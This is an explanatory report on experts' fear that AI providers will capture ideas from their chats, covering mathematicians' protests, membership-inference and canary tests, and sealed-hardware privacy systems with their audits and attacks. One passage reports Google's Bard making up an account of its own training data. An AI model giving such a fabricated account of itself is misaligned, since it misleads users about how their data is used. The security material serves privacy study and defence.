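Some participants split their ideas across several chats or several companies' models, hoping that no single system would receive the whole idea. Splitting an idea within one account offers limited protection, because the provider still has all the pieces and a memory feature may recombine them. Using several companies is safer if each gets a different piece. But participants also described sending the same prompt to several models and combining the answers, which exposes the idea to more companies.

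In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, only eight people said their precautions were ineffective, so the paper overstates the finding when it says participants "largely" thought so. Those eight had good reason for doubt, since they couldn't check whether a deleted chat was really gone. For several months in 2025, a court order made OpenAI keep many consumer chats that users had deleted.

Other beliefs were less accurate. Some participants trusted paid accounts with important manuscripts, although training is on by default for ChatGPT Plus and Pro. Others thought that their chats would be diluted in a huge training set. The study calls this a fallacy, which is fair for fine-tuning but seems too harsh for pre-training. Dilution also doesn't stop someone from reading the chat.

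The study's most surprising claim is that fear of losing an idea makes people use AI more, because they want to publish before anyone else can and the tools help them work faster. One participant weighed productivity against anxiety and concluded, "I still choose productivity." The claim is based on three people, enough to show that the reaction exists but not that it is common. The reaction is plausible for a doctoral student, who has a deadline and may have no university system to use instead.

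Moving to a protected system takes money or an employer who will pay. Participants complained that running a model locally was expensive and gave worse results than the best commercial models. One participant thought that researchers in science and engineering took more precautions than those in the humanities.

### Mathematicians who have given up AI

The strongest evidence that some experts are staying away entirely comes from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM). AHM announced its launch in *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) on 12 September, four days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members don't prompt AI tools when they look for proofs, explore examples or think up research questions.

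In early October, AHM's *Members* page listed 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October there were 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). The caucus share was about 65% both times, but this is weak evidence about mathematicians in general, because people who dislike AI are the most likely to join. Membership is open to anyone in mathematical research from graduate level upwards, so the count doesn't show how many members are leading experts. It also doesn't show how many had used AI before they signed.

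The caucus exists to affirm "the inherent value of human mathematics". AHM also objects to corporate influence, environmental damage and the loss of deep understanding among students, but its account of its purpose doesn't mention chats. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the founders were already at work before the Navier–Stokes news, so the dispute over Buckmaster's Codex sessions can't explain why they started the caucus. The dispute may still have brought in members.

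Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, is one of the most accomplished people known to abstain. Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026) attributes to him a statement on the University of Edinburgh's website that compares mathematical ideas to children who need years of nurture. In the statement, he says he is "pondering my mathematical ideas without use of AI". If he abstains because he thinks ideas need that nurture, a perfect guarantee of confidentiality wouldn't change his mind.

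Others worry about their careers. András Juhász of Oxford wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and that many recent statements reflect this. Someone with that fear might refuse to help improve the models even if nobody could trace an idea back to her chats.

About a third of AHM's members haven't joined the caucus and remain free to use AI in research. This leaves an odd gap in the pledge all members make not to work with commercial AI companies by providing "mathematical knowledge". The pledge seems to be about jobs and consulting, but a member who works through a lemma on a consumer account with training switched on also gives the company mathematical knowledge.

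### What the mathematicians' statements ask for

Mathematicians also protested collectively in the autumn of 2026, mostly about credit, the pace of AI-generated results and how companies publish them. The most prominent protest was a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists on 11 September, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies do harm by using famous problems as benchmarks.

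The declaration comes closest to discussing idea capture when it warns of "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The complaint is that companies rush to announce solutions without taking time to cite earlier work. It doesn't mention conversations with chatbots.

More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The disagreement that followed wasn't about user data either. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied on the same site that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. Gowers gave his reasons for not signing in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), though he joined a new advisory group on the subject.

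That body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), has nine members. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the members are unpaid and that no AI company takes part in their discussions.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If companies release results anyway, it asks them to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

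Some of these records would help in a dispute over idea capture. For instance, an honest account of how a company chose its problem could show that it had acted on a rumour. AGMAI also wants companies to search the literature and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model found it independently. But that search wouldn't find the mathematician's lemma if she had written it only in her own drafts and a private chat.

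A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics. 吕 (2026) writes in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI*, a Chinese news report, that an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the files covered 372 groups of results. OpenAI said it had drawn on the advisory group's recommendations. AHM replied in its *Statements* (2026) that OpenAI had ignored the most important one, and urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". The association objected to the release of so much work at once and to research that mathematicians hadn't asked for, but did not complain about training on conversations.

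Concern about user data appears mostly in commentary around these statements. An anonymous researcher in the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) listed the possible use of private data among several questions raised by Buckmaster's account. The Ukrainian news report *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) describes mathematicians wondering whether their use of Codex had contributed to OpenAI's newer models. Сизов doesn't say how many mathematicians wondered this, or whether any of them stopped using Codex.

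Сизов also points to a broader incentive for secrecy. If a company can spend tens of millions of dollars to finish a proof first, it is risky to reveal a promising approach anywhere. Avoiding chatbots wouldn't help the mathematician if the company heard about her approach from someone who attended her seminar. She might then stop giving early talks, which would hurt her colleagues more than the company.

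Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October, contains a possible sign that the most expert users are staying away. It suggests that departments consider accepting research statements from job applicants "without any mention of future research plans". The report doesn't explain why. The aim may be to protect applicants' ideas, or the reason may be that nobody can plan five years of research while AI is solving open problems every month.

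### Stated fear and actual use

People often share sensitive material with tools they say they distrust. Samsung discovered its engineers' leaks in the same month that most respondents to a company survey called generative AI a security risk. In the interviews, nearly half the participants worried about their work getting out, yet one participant had uploaded an entire unpublished draft for advice, and another admitted to leaving names in interview transcripts.

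Surveying experts about whether confidentiality worries them will therefore exaggerate how many are staying away. Researchers would need to ask what experts last decided not to type and what they did instead. Figures on measured use are also incomplete. The security vendor Cyberhaven's estimate of how often people expose sensitive data to AI tools, for example, leaves out everything they chose not to enter.

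The reason for the fear also matters. A lawyer who keeps a client's documents out of a chatbot is usually protecting the client, and a physician is usually protecting the patient. An engineer may be following her employer's rules. All three would truthfully say that confidentiality holds them back, even if they had never considered that a provider might take their own ideas.

Company bans mostly reflect this kind of duty, and some companies later replaced them with protected systems. Samsung meant its ban to be temporary. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in early 2023, and by the following year it had given tens of thousands of employees an in-house assistant that used OpenAI's models. The bank had changed the terms on which its data reached a model. Bans also don't show what employees would have chosen for themselves, and some employees may have kept using the tools through personal accounts,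 where the default protection is weaker.

### When is the risk worth taking?

Suppose that the mathematician cares only about time. Let G be the number of months the tool would save her, L the number she would lose if someone else published her idea first, and p the chance that using the tool causes this. She should use the tool if

G > p × L

If the tool saves her two months and capture would set her back twelve, she breaks even when p is 2/12, or one in six. If p is lower, she does better on average by using the tool. The chance p includes only losses that her chats would cause, so it excludes cases where a rival was going to publish first anyway.

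For an ordinary conversation, p is probably far below one in six, because a model seems to learn very little from a few scattered chats. But nobody has measured p, and it would be higher if the provider used her chats in fine-tuning, turned her lemma into a training task, or was itself trying to solve the famous problem she was working on.

The size of the loss varies just as much. If a five-year project depends on the lemma, L might be 60 months, and the break-even chance falls to one in 30. This is the best argument for expecting the most expert users to stay away, because they have the most to lose from a single conversation. But a tenured professor can withstand the loss of a result more easily than a doctoral student who needs it for her thesis.

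The answer also depends on what she would do instead. Suppose she could save one of the two months by using AI only for literature searches and editing, at no risk to the lemma. Full use would then save her only one more month, so the break-even chance drops to one in 12. Opting out of training is even easier to justify. Twelve months of work is roughly 2,000 hours, so if opting out takes five minutes and she loses no features, it is worthwhile as long as it lowers p by more than about one in 24,000.

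Competition gives her more reason to use the tool. Without it, she needs two more months, and each month carries a 5% risk that somebody else publishes first. The delay therefore adds about a 10% chance of losing twelve months, or 1.2 months on average. Using the tool is now worth 3.2 months to her, and she breaks even at 3.2/12, or about 27%. The interviewees who used AI more because they feared being overtaken were reasoning in a similar way. If all her rivals also use the tool, their head starts largely cancel out, but the provider has received everyone's ideas.

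Universities could change this calculation without help from the AI companies. Harvard CMSA recommends giving less weight to being the first to prove a result, and valuing independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps them. If a department credited her independent proof and this cut her loss from twelve months to six, the original break-even chance would double to one in three.

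All these numbers are invented, and the rule leaves out some good reasons for refusing. She may think the company has no right to her work, however small the chance that it matters. She may also have promised a co-author to keep the project private, in which case she isn't free to take the bet.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

A provider has no record of the questions people decide not to ask. Someone who never opens an account leaves no logs, and if a user withholds a lemma and asks only harmless questions, her logs look the same as those of someone with no lemma to withhold. Even a sudden drop in use by mathematicians in September 2026 would be hard to interpret, because they might have been protesting about credit, following AHM's call or trying a rival's product.

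Experts also have reasons to abstain that are unrelated to capture. They may find the answers unreliable in their specialty, enjoy the work they would hand over, or agree with Scholze that ideas need slow human attention. Asking them to choose one reason on a form won't separate these very well, since most people who avoid a product can give several.

An experiment could test this better by changing only the privacy guarantee. Researchers would recruit experts, including some who avoid AI, and ask each to rank ten current problems by importance and seal the list in an envelope. They would then randomly give half the group an ordinary account with training switched off, and the other half the same model on a system whose operator couldn't read or keep their prompts. After six months, participants would open their lists and report the ranks of the problems they had worked on with the AI, so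 nobody else would need to see the problems themselves.

If fear of capture matters, people with the stronger guarantee should bring more of their top-ranked problems. If both groups hold those problems back equally often, something else is stopping them. The study would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of experts who bring their most important problem. Recruiting that many research mathematicians would be hard, though engineers would be easier to find. The researchers would also have to describe data handling to both groups in equal detail, because a long explanation of the safeguards could make people nervous.

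Anthropic could look for evidence in its own records. In the autumn of 2025 it began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats, while its business terms continued to exclude training. If fear of having their work used for training changes how specialists behave, those on consumer accounts should have started bringing fewer unpublished problems, relative to similar specialists on business accounts. New models and features probably wouldn't explain such a difference, because they would have reached both groups at about the same time. But to count unpublished problems, Anthropic would have to identify them in old conversations, which is the kind of inspection that worried users want to avoid. The comparison would also miss anyone who closed their account.

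### What providers lose

What a provider loses depends on how the expert protects herself. If she moves from a personal plan to her university's account, the provider still gets paid but normally loses the right to train on her chats. If she keeps her subscription and uses it only for editing, the provider can still train on what she types, but it learns little about research. It may also conclude from her chats that mathematicians mainly want help with their prose, and design its next product for that.

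Experts' corrections are the most obvious loss. In mathematics, a provider can replace some of them with automatic checking. OpenAI could attempt thousands of published open problems without waiting for users to bring them to ChatGPT, and proof-checking software can reject a bad argument. No similar check can determine whether a surgical plan is wise or whether a strange laboratory result comes from a contaminated sample, so losing experts' corrections would probably do more harm in those fields.

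Providers can also hire experts to write problems and correct answers, but AHM's members have promised to refuse such work. Providers will still have enough mathematicians if a thousand refuse, though the loss could matter in a specialty with only a dozen people. Mathematicians' public support is harder to buy than their work. Howlett notes that Terence Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before he signed the Fields Medallists' declaration.

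Mathematicians could cause a larger loss by delaying publication than by keeping their work out of chatbots. The approach behind the AI's Navier–Stokes proof came from published papers. If mathematicians hold back partial results until they finish the whole proof, AI companies and other mathematicians will have less new work to build on.

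## Can users find out whether their conversations were used?

Users who have access only to the public model can rarely find out whether a provider trained on their conversations. Statistical tests can detect the average effect of training on a group of texts, but they miss most individual texts. The best tests also need information that a chatbot's users don't have. A user who plans ahead can get better evidence by planting random strings in her chats. Legal requests and private records help establish dates and settings, but not the contents of a training set.

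### What a model's loss can reveal

Suppose the mathematician suspects that a new model was trained on a draft she pasted into a chat last spring. The standard test is membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes as querying a model to predict whether a particular example was in its training data.

Most versions start from the model's loss L(x) on a text x, which is the average over its tokens of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Training on the draft lowers its loss, but the loss may be low for other reasons. Any good model finds a page of standard definitions easy to predict. Stronger tests therefore subtract the difficulty of the text, using a reference model that is as similar as possible but didn't train on the draft:

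score(x) = L_reference(x) − L_model(x)

If the reference model's loss is 2.12 and the new model's is 2.10, the score is 0.02. The tester must then decide how high a score must be to count as a sign of training. Carlini and colleagues argued that such a test should be judged by how many training texts it identifies while wrongly flagging almost none of the others, for example at most 0.1% of them, rather than by its average accuracy. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

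### How often the test works

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest attacks under conditions no chatbot user could match. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and generally used 128 of them as references for an attack. Some of these reference models had trained on the text in question and some hadn't, so the researchers could check which group the target model resembled.

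The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a text from the training set scores higher than one from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. When models trained on a suitably sized dataset for one pass, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. One model's AUC rose from 0.573 after its first pass through the data to 0.797 after its tenth. But for many individual texts the answer was close to chance, and it could change with the random order of the training data.

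The researchers also tried to extract the texts that the attack had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with a 90% chance of success. So if a model doesn't reproduce the mathematician's draft, that is little evidence that the draft wasn't in its training data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, had an even better reference model, the developer's own release of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training with the data in the original order, but replaced some of the data with one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The released model was trained on the same data apart from these substitutions.

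Training on a new document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to the document it was paired with. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs. But with a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on, and a refined version caught 8.8%. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to identify than research papers, provided the researchers set a separate threshold for them.

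A positive result from a test with those error rates multiplies the odds that the provider trained on the text by 3.8. If the mathematician thought there was an even chance that the provider had used her draft, a positive result would raise that chance to 79%. If she had put the chance at one in 500, it would rise to only 0.8%.

Repeated drafts would make it easier for her to find out. The basic test detected 41% of research papers the model had been trained on four times and 79% of those it had been trained on eight times, although there were only about 100 pairs at each level. After further training turned the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

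All these results depend on the twin. Without a reference model, none of the tests Banaei and colleagues tried had an AUC above 0.566. Someone testing ChatGPT has only the deployed model and can't train any others, which rules out the strongest attacks. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats this situation as the most realistic.

### Why a high score isn't proof

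Suppose the mathematician runs a test for whether the model was trained on her draft, and the draft gets a remarkably high score. To persuade a judge, she must show that a model trained in the same way, but without her draft, would be unlikely to give it such a score. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she can't, because she has no way to measure this false-positive rate. She doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and couldn't afford to repeat the training if she did.

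Researchers have tried to get around this by measuring how the same model scores texts it can't have seen, such as articles published after its cut-off date. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may score them differently for that reason alone. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which classifiers beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks without using the model at all, relying only on differences between the two sets of texts.

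An author might instead compare a model's loss on her final draft with its loss on earlier versions that she never shared. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions tend to be better written, which could explain a lower loss. Publication can also lower the loss. If J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list, a model that had never been trained on her books would still give it a higher probability than the other names, because the web is full of writing about Harry Potter. This second objection is weaker for an unpublished lemma, but it still applies if the author has given a seminar on it or a co-author has discussed it in his own chats.

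Training on similar documents can also cause a false alarm. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flagged texts that merely resembled training examples, and pointed out that an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court. Banaei and colleagues found in an experiment that training a model on papers from the preprint site arXiv made other arXiv papers, which it had never seen, more predictable. That gain was nearly twice the extra effect of training on a particular paper. A provider that trained on a hundred published papers in the mathematician's field could therefore appear to have trained on her draft.

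### The canary test

Zhang and colleagues show that a user can avoid this difficulty by choosing something at random before the provider collects her data. The mathematician could have a program on her own computer generate 1,000 strings of twelve random letters. She then picks one at random, leaves the dated list and her choice with a colleague, and pastes only the chosen string, the canary, into her chats. When the provider releases a new model, she calculates its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

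If the provider didn't train on her chats, the model has no information about which string she drew. It may find some strings easier to predict than others, but her draw was equally likely to land on any of them. The chance that her canary ranks first is therefore 1 in 1,000. More generally, if X is the set of strings and she counts any rank up to k as a success,

false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

This holds whatever data the provider used and however it trained the model, because at most k of the strings can be in the top k places for any given model. The weakest part of judging a resemblance between a lemma and a model's answer was guessing how often an innocent provider's model would produce the same result. With the strings, she sets that rate herself by choosing how many to generate.

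The probability that the provider trained on her chats also depends on how likely that was before the test and how often the test detects training, so the result still doesn't mean the probability is 99.9%. She also has to count every attempt, because if she tests ten models that weren't trained on her chats, the chance that her canary comes first in at least one can be as high as 1%.

Several canaries can together give strong evidence even when each gives only a weak signal. Suppose she draws five, each from its own list of 1,000, and all five rank in the top 100 of their lists. If the model wasn't trained on them, each has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking that high, so the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. She has to choose this rule before she sees the ranks.

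### What spoils the test in practice

Her first problem is that chatbots return text, not the probability of a string she supplies. She could show the model the whole list and ask which string looks most familiar. The 1 in 1,000 guarantee would still hold, but a faint trace of the canary would hardly ever affect the answer. She could also type the first half of the canary and see whether the model completes it, but this works only if the model has memorized the canary well enough for extraction. Either way, she should use a new account, since a memory feature might find the canary in her old chats.

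The canary may not survive the provider's filters. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) lists filtering before training and forgetting in later training among the ways planted marks get lost. De-identification could also remove the canary, because twelve random letters look like a password, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks passwords and access keys.

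If a canary does survive, the model may see it too rarely. In the Smart Compose experiment, even a canary inserted 10,000 times scored only about well enough to rank first among 1,000 candidates. Models can learn more from each exposure in a small fine-tuning set, but a user can't know whether her chats went into one. Banaei and colleagues also found that the scores of random text varied erratically from one training run to the next.

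The work on fictitious knowledge suggests replacing random strings with plausible invented facts, which are harder to filter out and which a user can test for by asking the model questions. The mathematician might invent a seminar with ten details and draw each at random from four options. A later model that had not been trained on these details would have a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of answering all ten multiple-choice questions correctly. In the fictitious-knowledge experiments, models memorized such facts better when the data contained more text about them. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that steer the topic and reports an AUC above 0.86 even if someone paraphrases the whole document. Both methods are meant for authors whose documents end up in training data, and one person's chats may supply too little text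 for either.

Even a perfect canary test can show only whether the provider trained on the canary string, not whether it used the mathematician's lemma. If the canary ranked first, she would know that the provider had trained on text from her chats, but not that the model had learned the lemma. If it ranked 600th, the provider could still have turned the lemma into a training task and left the canary out.

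The test is more useful for checking whether a company keeps a promise not to train on a user's conversations. OpenAI openly trains on conversations by default, so a user who kept that setting would learn little from a positive result. If she had opted out before planting the canary, the same result would be strong evidence that OpenAI had trained on her conversation anyway.

### Asking the company

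*Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, covers the European right to a copy of one's personal data. A company that receives such a request must also explain what it uses the data for, but it can truthfully answer "improving our models" without identifying the chats it selected or the models it trained on them.

The separate European right to move data to another service is narrower. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that the right covers data the user provided or the service observed, but not data the system generated, so a proof that the chatbot repaired may not be covered.

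Users shouldn't have to discover these uses for themselves. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform them. But a company can presumably meet much of that duty with a general notice, and the mathematician won't learn from it what happened to her draft.

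California's privacy law also lets people ask what a company holds about them. In *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI*, Breunig (2023) published his full correspondence with OpenAI from trying to find out what personal data it used for training. He first wrote in February 2023, and 22 days later a representative asked for his phone number and told him that OpenAI had excluded his organization's data from training, though he hadn't asked it to. The law gives companies 45 days to respond, or 90 if they explain the delay. Breunig pointed this out on day 51, and two days later OpenAI replied that it had searched its training data for his verified personal data and "did not find any hits".

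Breunig had never supplied any verified data. When he asked what OpenAI had searched for, it told him a month later that it had used the first name on his support profile, his email address and his user ID. He then got ChatGPT to produce his email address. OpenAI replied that the model could have guessed it, since it was just his first initial and surname at Gmail, and later confirmed that the address wasn't in the training set. The exchange ended after 101 days.

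OpenAI's explanation was plausible, but Breunig could not check it. A search like that would also miss de-identified chats, so the mathematician would do better to supply a distinctive passage and ask which of her chats the company selected for training and when. The company may reply that it can no longer connect the training data to her.

### Asking the chatbot

Users cannot find out by asking the chatbot, because neither a "yes" nor a "no" is reliable. A model's weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on, so when a user asks about training, the model generates a plausible answer, as it does for any other question. In 2023 Google's Bard generated a reply to a user that listed Gmail among its training data. Google denied it, and Willison treated the answer as a fabrication.

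If the mathematician pastes in her lemma and asks whether the model has seen it before, the reply may also draw on saved memories of her earlier chats. Her message gives the provider another copy of the lemma.

### What private records can show

Dated drafts can show that she had the lemma first. If she doesn't want to reveal it, she can publish a cryptographic hash of the draft, a short code that anyone can check against the original but can't turn back into the text. Neither method shows that a provider used her work. OpenAI, for instance, recognized Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the forced Euler equations but didn't settle whether their data had helped its models.

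Her account records are more useful for the question of training. She can export her chats with their dates, take screenshots of the training setting, and note which plan she had and which answers she rated. She should also keep the chatbot's replies, since they show which parts of the proof came from her. These records may be enough to clear a provider if they show that she first typed the lemma after a model's training cut-off, though she would have to rely on the provider for the cut-off date.

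Users can't show that a provider used a chat, or even that it honoured an opt-out, because they can't audit the setting, as Notebookcheck points out. Andreas Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial because he can't tell from his own files whether it is true.

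## Can a provider be made unable to read a conversation?

A provider can mostly prevent itself from reading a conversation by processing it on a sealed machine, so that its staff can't read the text and its training systems never receive it. Apple, Google and Meta already do this for some AI features. The protection depends on trusting the chip makers, and it is weaker against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware. It also doesn't seem to be available yet for the chatbots and coding agents that most experts want to use.

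Opt-outs and zero-retention contracts are promises by a company that can still read the text. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp don't need such promises, because only the two people's phones hold the keys and the company can't read the messages it carries. But Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) pointed out that with a chatbot, the provider is often one of the two ends of the conversation. The model runs on the provider's computers and has to work on readable text. The way around this is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its contents.

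### One question, step by step

Meta's Private Processing system is a good example because the company has described it in detail. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the system for conversations with its chatbot in WhatsApp. Suppose the mathematician uses Incognito Chat to ask about her lemma. The steps below follow Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026).

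Her phone first hides who is asking. It obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying her. It then connects through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see her network address but can't read her message, which reaches Meta encrypted and without her address. This makes it hard for Meta to steer her to a machine it has tampered with, as long as Meta and the relay company don't work together.

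Next comes remote attestation. Her phone sends a random number, called a nonce, to the sealed machine and gets back a signed report. In simplified form,

report = Sign_chip( H(software), H(public key), nonce )

Here H is a hash, which changes if anything in the original changes, and Sign_chip is a signature made with a secret key unique to that processor. The phone checks the signature against a root key that comes from the chip maker, AMD, and is built into the app. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the software's hash appears in a public log kept by another company, Cloudflare. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the lemma.

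The signature shows that a genuine AMD processor is running software with that hash. The nonce shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one. Because the report includes the public key, she knows that the matching private key is inside the sealed machine. The log shows that Meta has publicly registered this version, so it can't secretly give her a different one. None of this shows that the software is harmless, so somebody still has to inspect the program.

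The phone and the sealed machine then agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts the lemma with it. Meta's other servers pass along text they can't decrypt. Inside the sealed machine, the software decrypts the lemma, the model writes an answer, and the software encrypts that answer before sending it out. The processor also encrypts what it keeps in main memory, so an administrator who inspects the memory should see only scrambled data.

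Finally, the software doesn't keep the conversation after it replies. It has no database and doesn't write requests to disk, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with every follow-up question. Attestation proves which program ran, but the user has to rely on whoever has inspected that program to confirm that it stores nothing.

Web search is one large gap in this protection. The model can search the web for current information, and its queries leave the sealed machine as readable text. Meta receives them and passes them to a search company. Meta says it doesn't link these searches to users, and it limits them to five per question and 100 characters each. But 100 characters is enough to name an open problem and the method that might solve it. Experts can prevent this by turning off web search in Incognito Chat.

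### What auditors found in Meta's system

A system can pass its attestation checks and still be insecure. Before the launch of Private Processing, the security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks examining it and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. For example, the software loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken the hash. A malicious employee could have used those files to run code that copied every message, and the phone would still have received a valid report.

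At first, the reports also lacked a nonce, a one-time value that shows a report is new, so anyone who broke into one sealed machine once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and kept receiving users' messages. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also lists a failure to verify the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta built the system, not from the basic idea. It still expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

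Outsiders still can't inspect everything. Meta offers its programs to "eligible researchers", but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Researchers also need to be able to rebuild the software themselves and get the same hash to be sure that the code they read is the code that runs. Trail of Bits rated this a severe problem and said that full reproducibility was still hard to achieve.

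The public log has had problems too. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it in May and found that 30 had never moved past their initial stage and ten hadn't been started. This doesn't show that Meta could read any chats, but it raises the question of whether anyone outside Meta could have noticed a change.

### The sealed systems of late 2026

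Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, using its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company began extending it in 2026 to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA processors for it. The models there build on the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple promises to publish every program for inspection and to give researchers access to live machines. For parts that could leak data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest chip maker couldn't defeat the check alone. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

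Ernst & Young has reported on Private Cloud Compute's provisioning system, in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). That kind of report tests whether a company follows its own controls. An attempt to break in would reveal more about flaws in the code.

Google's system, Private AI Compute, shows why the wording of these claims matters. Yagnik (2025) introduced it for Google in *Private AI Compute*, writing that "not even Google" could access users' data. The security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the system and reached a narrower conclusion. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against a rogue employee, but wrote that Google could expose data if it decided to "as a whole organization".

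Google has this power because it designs the chips that run the model and operates the central system that checks attestations. The user's phone trusts a key, and Google's infrastructure controls which servers may use that key. A mathematician would be well protected against a nosy administrator, but if she thought Google itself might want her lemma, she would still be relying on its promise not to read her conversations.

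Confer is a much smaller service from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal. Goodin (2026) reported that it runs entirely on open-source software and that users can cryptographically verify that this software is in place. Its weakness for experts is the model, which heise online could not definitively identify and assumed was an open one (*Confer*).

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to offer a sealed service of this kind, though OpenAI was considering encryption for temporary chats in 2025. Some of the two companies' business customers can avoid having prompts stored, but the text is still readable during processing, which is when the thieves in the Dragos experiment copied prompts. If the hosting companies had used sealed machines, the thieves would also have had to break into the sealed area.

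| System | Models | Can outsiders inspect the code? | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own, the newest built with Gemini technology | Yes, Apple promises to publish all programs | Ernst & Young, on controls |
| Google Private AI Compute | Gemini | Only hashes as of November 2025; more access planned | NCC Group |
| Meta Private Processing | Muse Spark | Eligible researchers can inspect programs, but not models | Trail of Bits, NCC Group |
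| Confer | Not stated, probably open-weight | Yes, open source | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | No sealed service apparent | – | – |

Google comes closest to sealing a leading model, since Yagnik describes the models in its system as Google's most capable. But at launch, the system only powered features on Pixel phones, such as suggestions and summaries of recordings. Apple's system handles harder tasks, including those where the model uses other software, but works through Apple's own features. Meta offers an open-ended chat, but it accepts only text, so the mathematician could type her lemma but not send a photo of her blackboard.

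A specialist who wants the tools that Buckmaster and Alpöge used, Claude and Codex, still has to let the provider's machines read her work.

### Attacks on the hardware

Sealed processors have to encrypt their main memory extremely fast, so they usually use a simplified method. If a program writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted text is the same both times. Someone watching the connection between the processor and the memory can use these repetitions to work out what the memory contains.

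Researchers showed in 2025 that this was a practical danger. In the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, they placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts, and the other two cost less than $1,000 each. Between them, the attacks broke protections from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also worked against newer servers and undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs.

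The most damaging result was the theft of attestation keys. An attacker with a stolen key can sign false reports, so an ordinary server can pass for a sealed one. The mathematician's phone would run every check correctly and still send her lemma to a server whose operator could read it.

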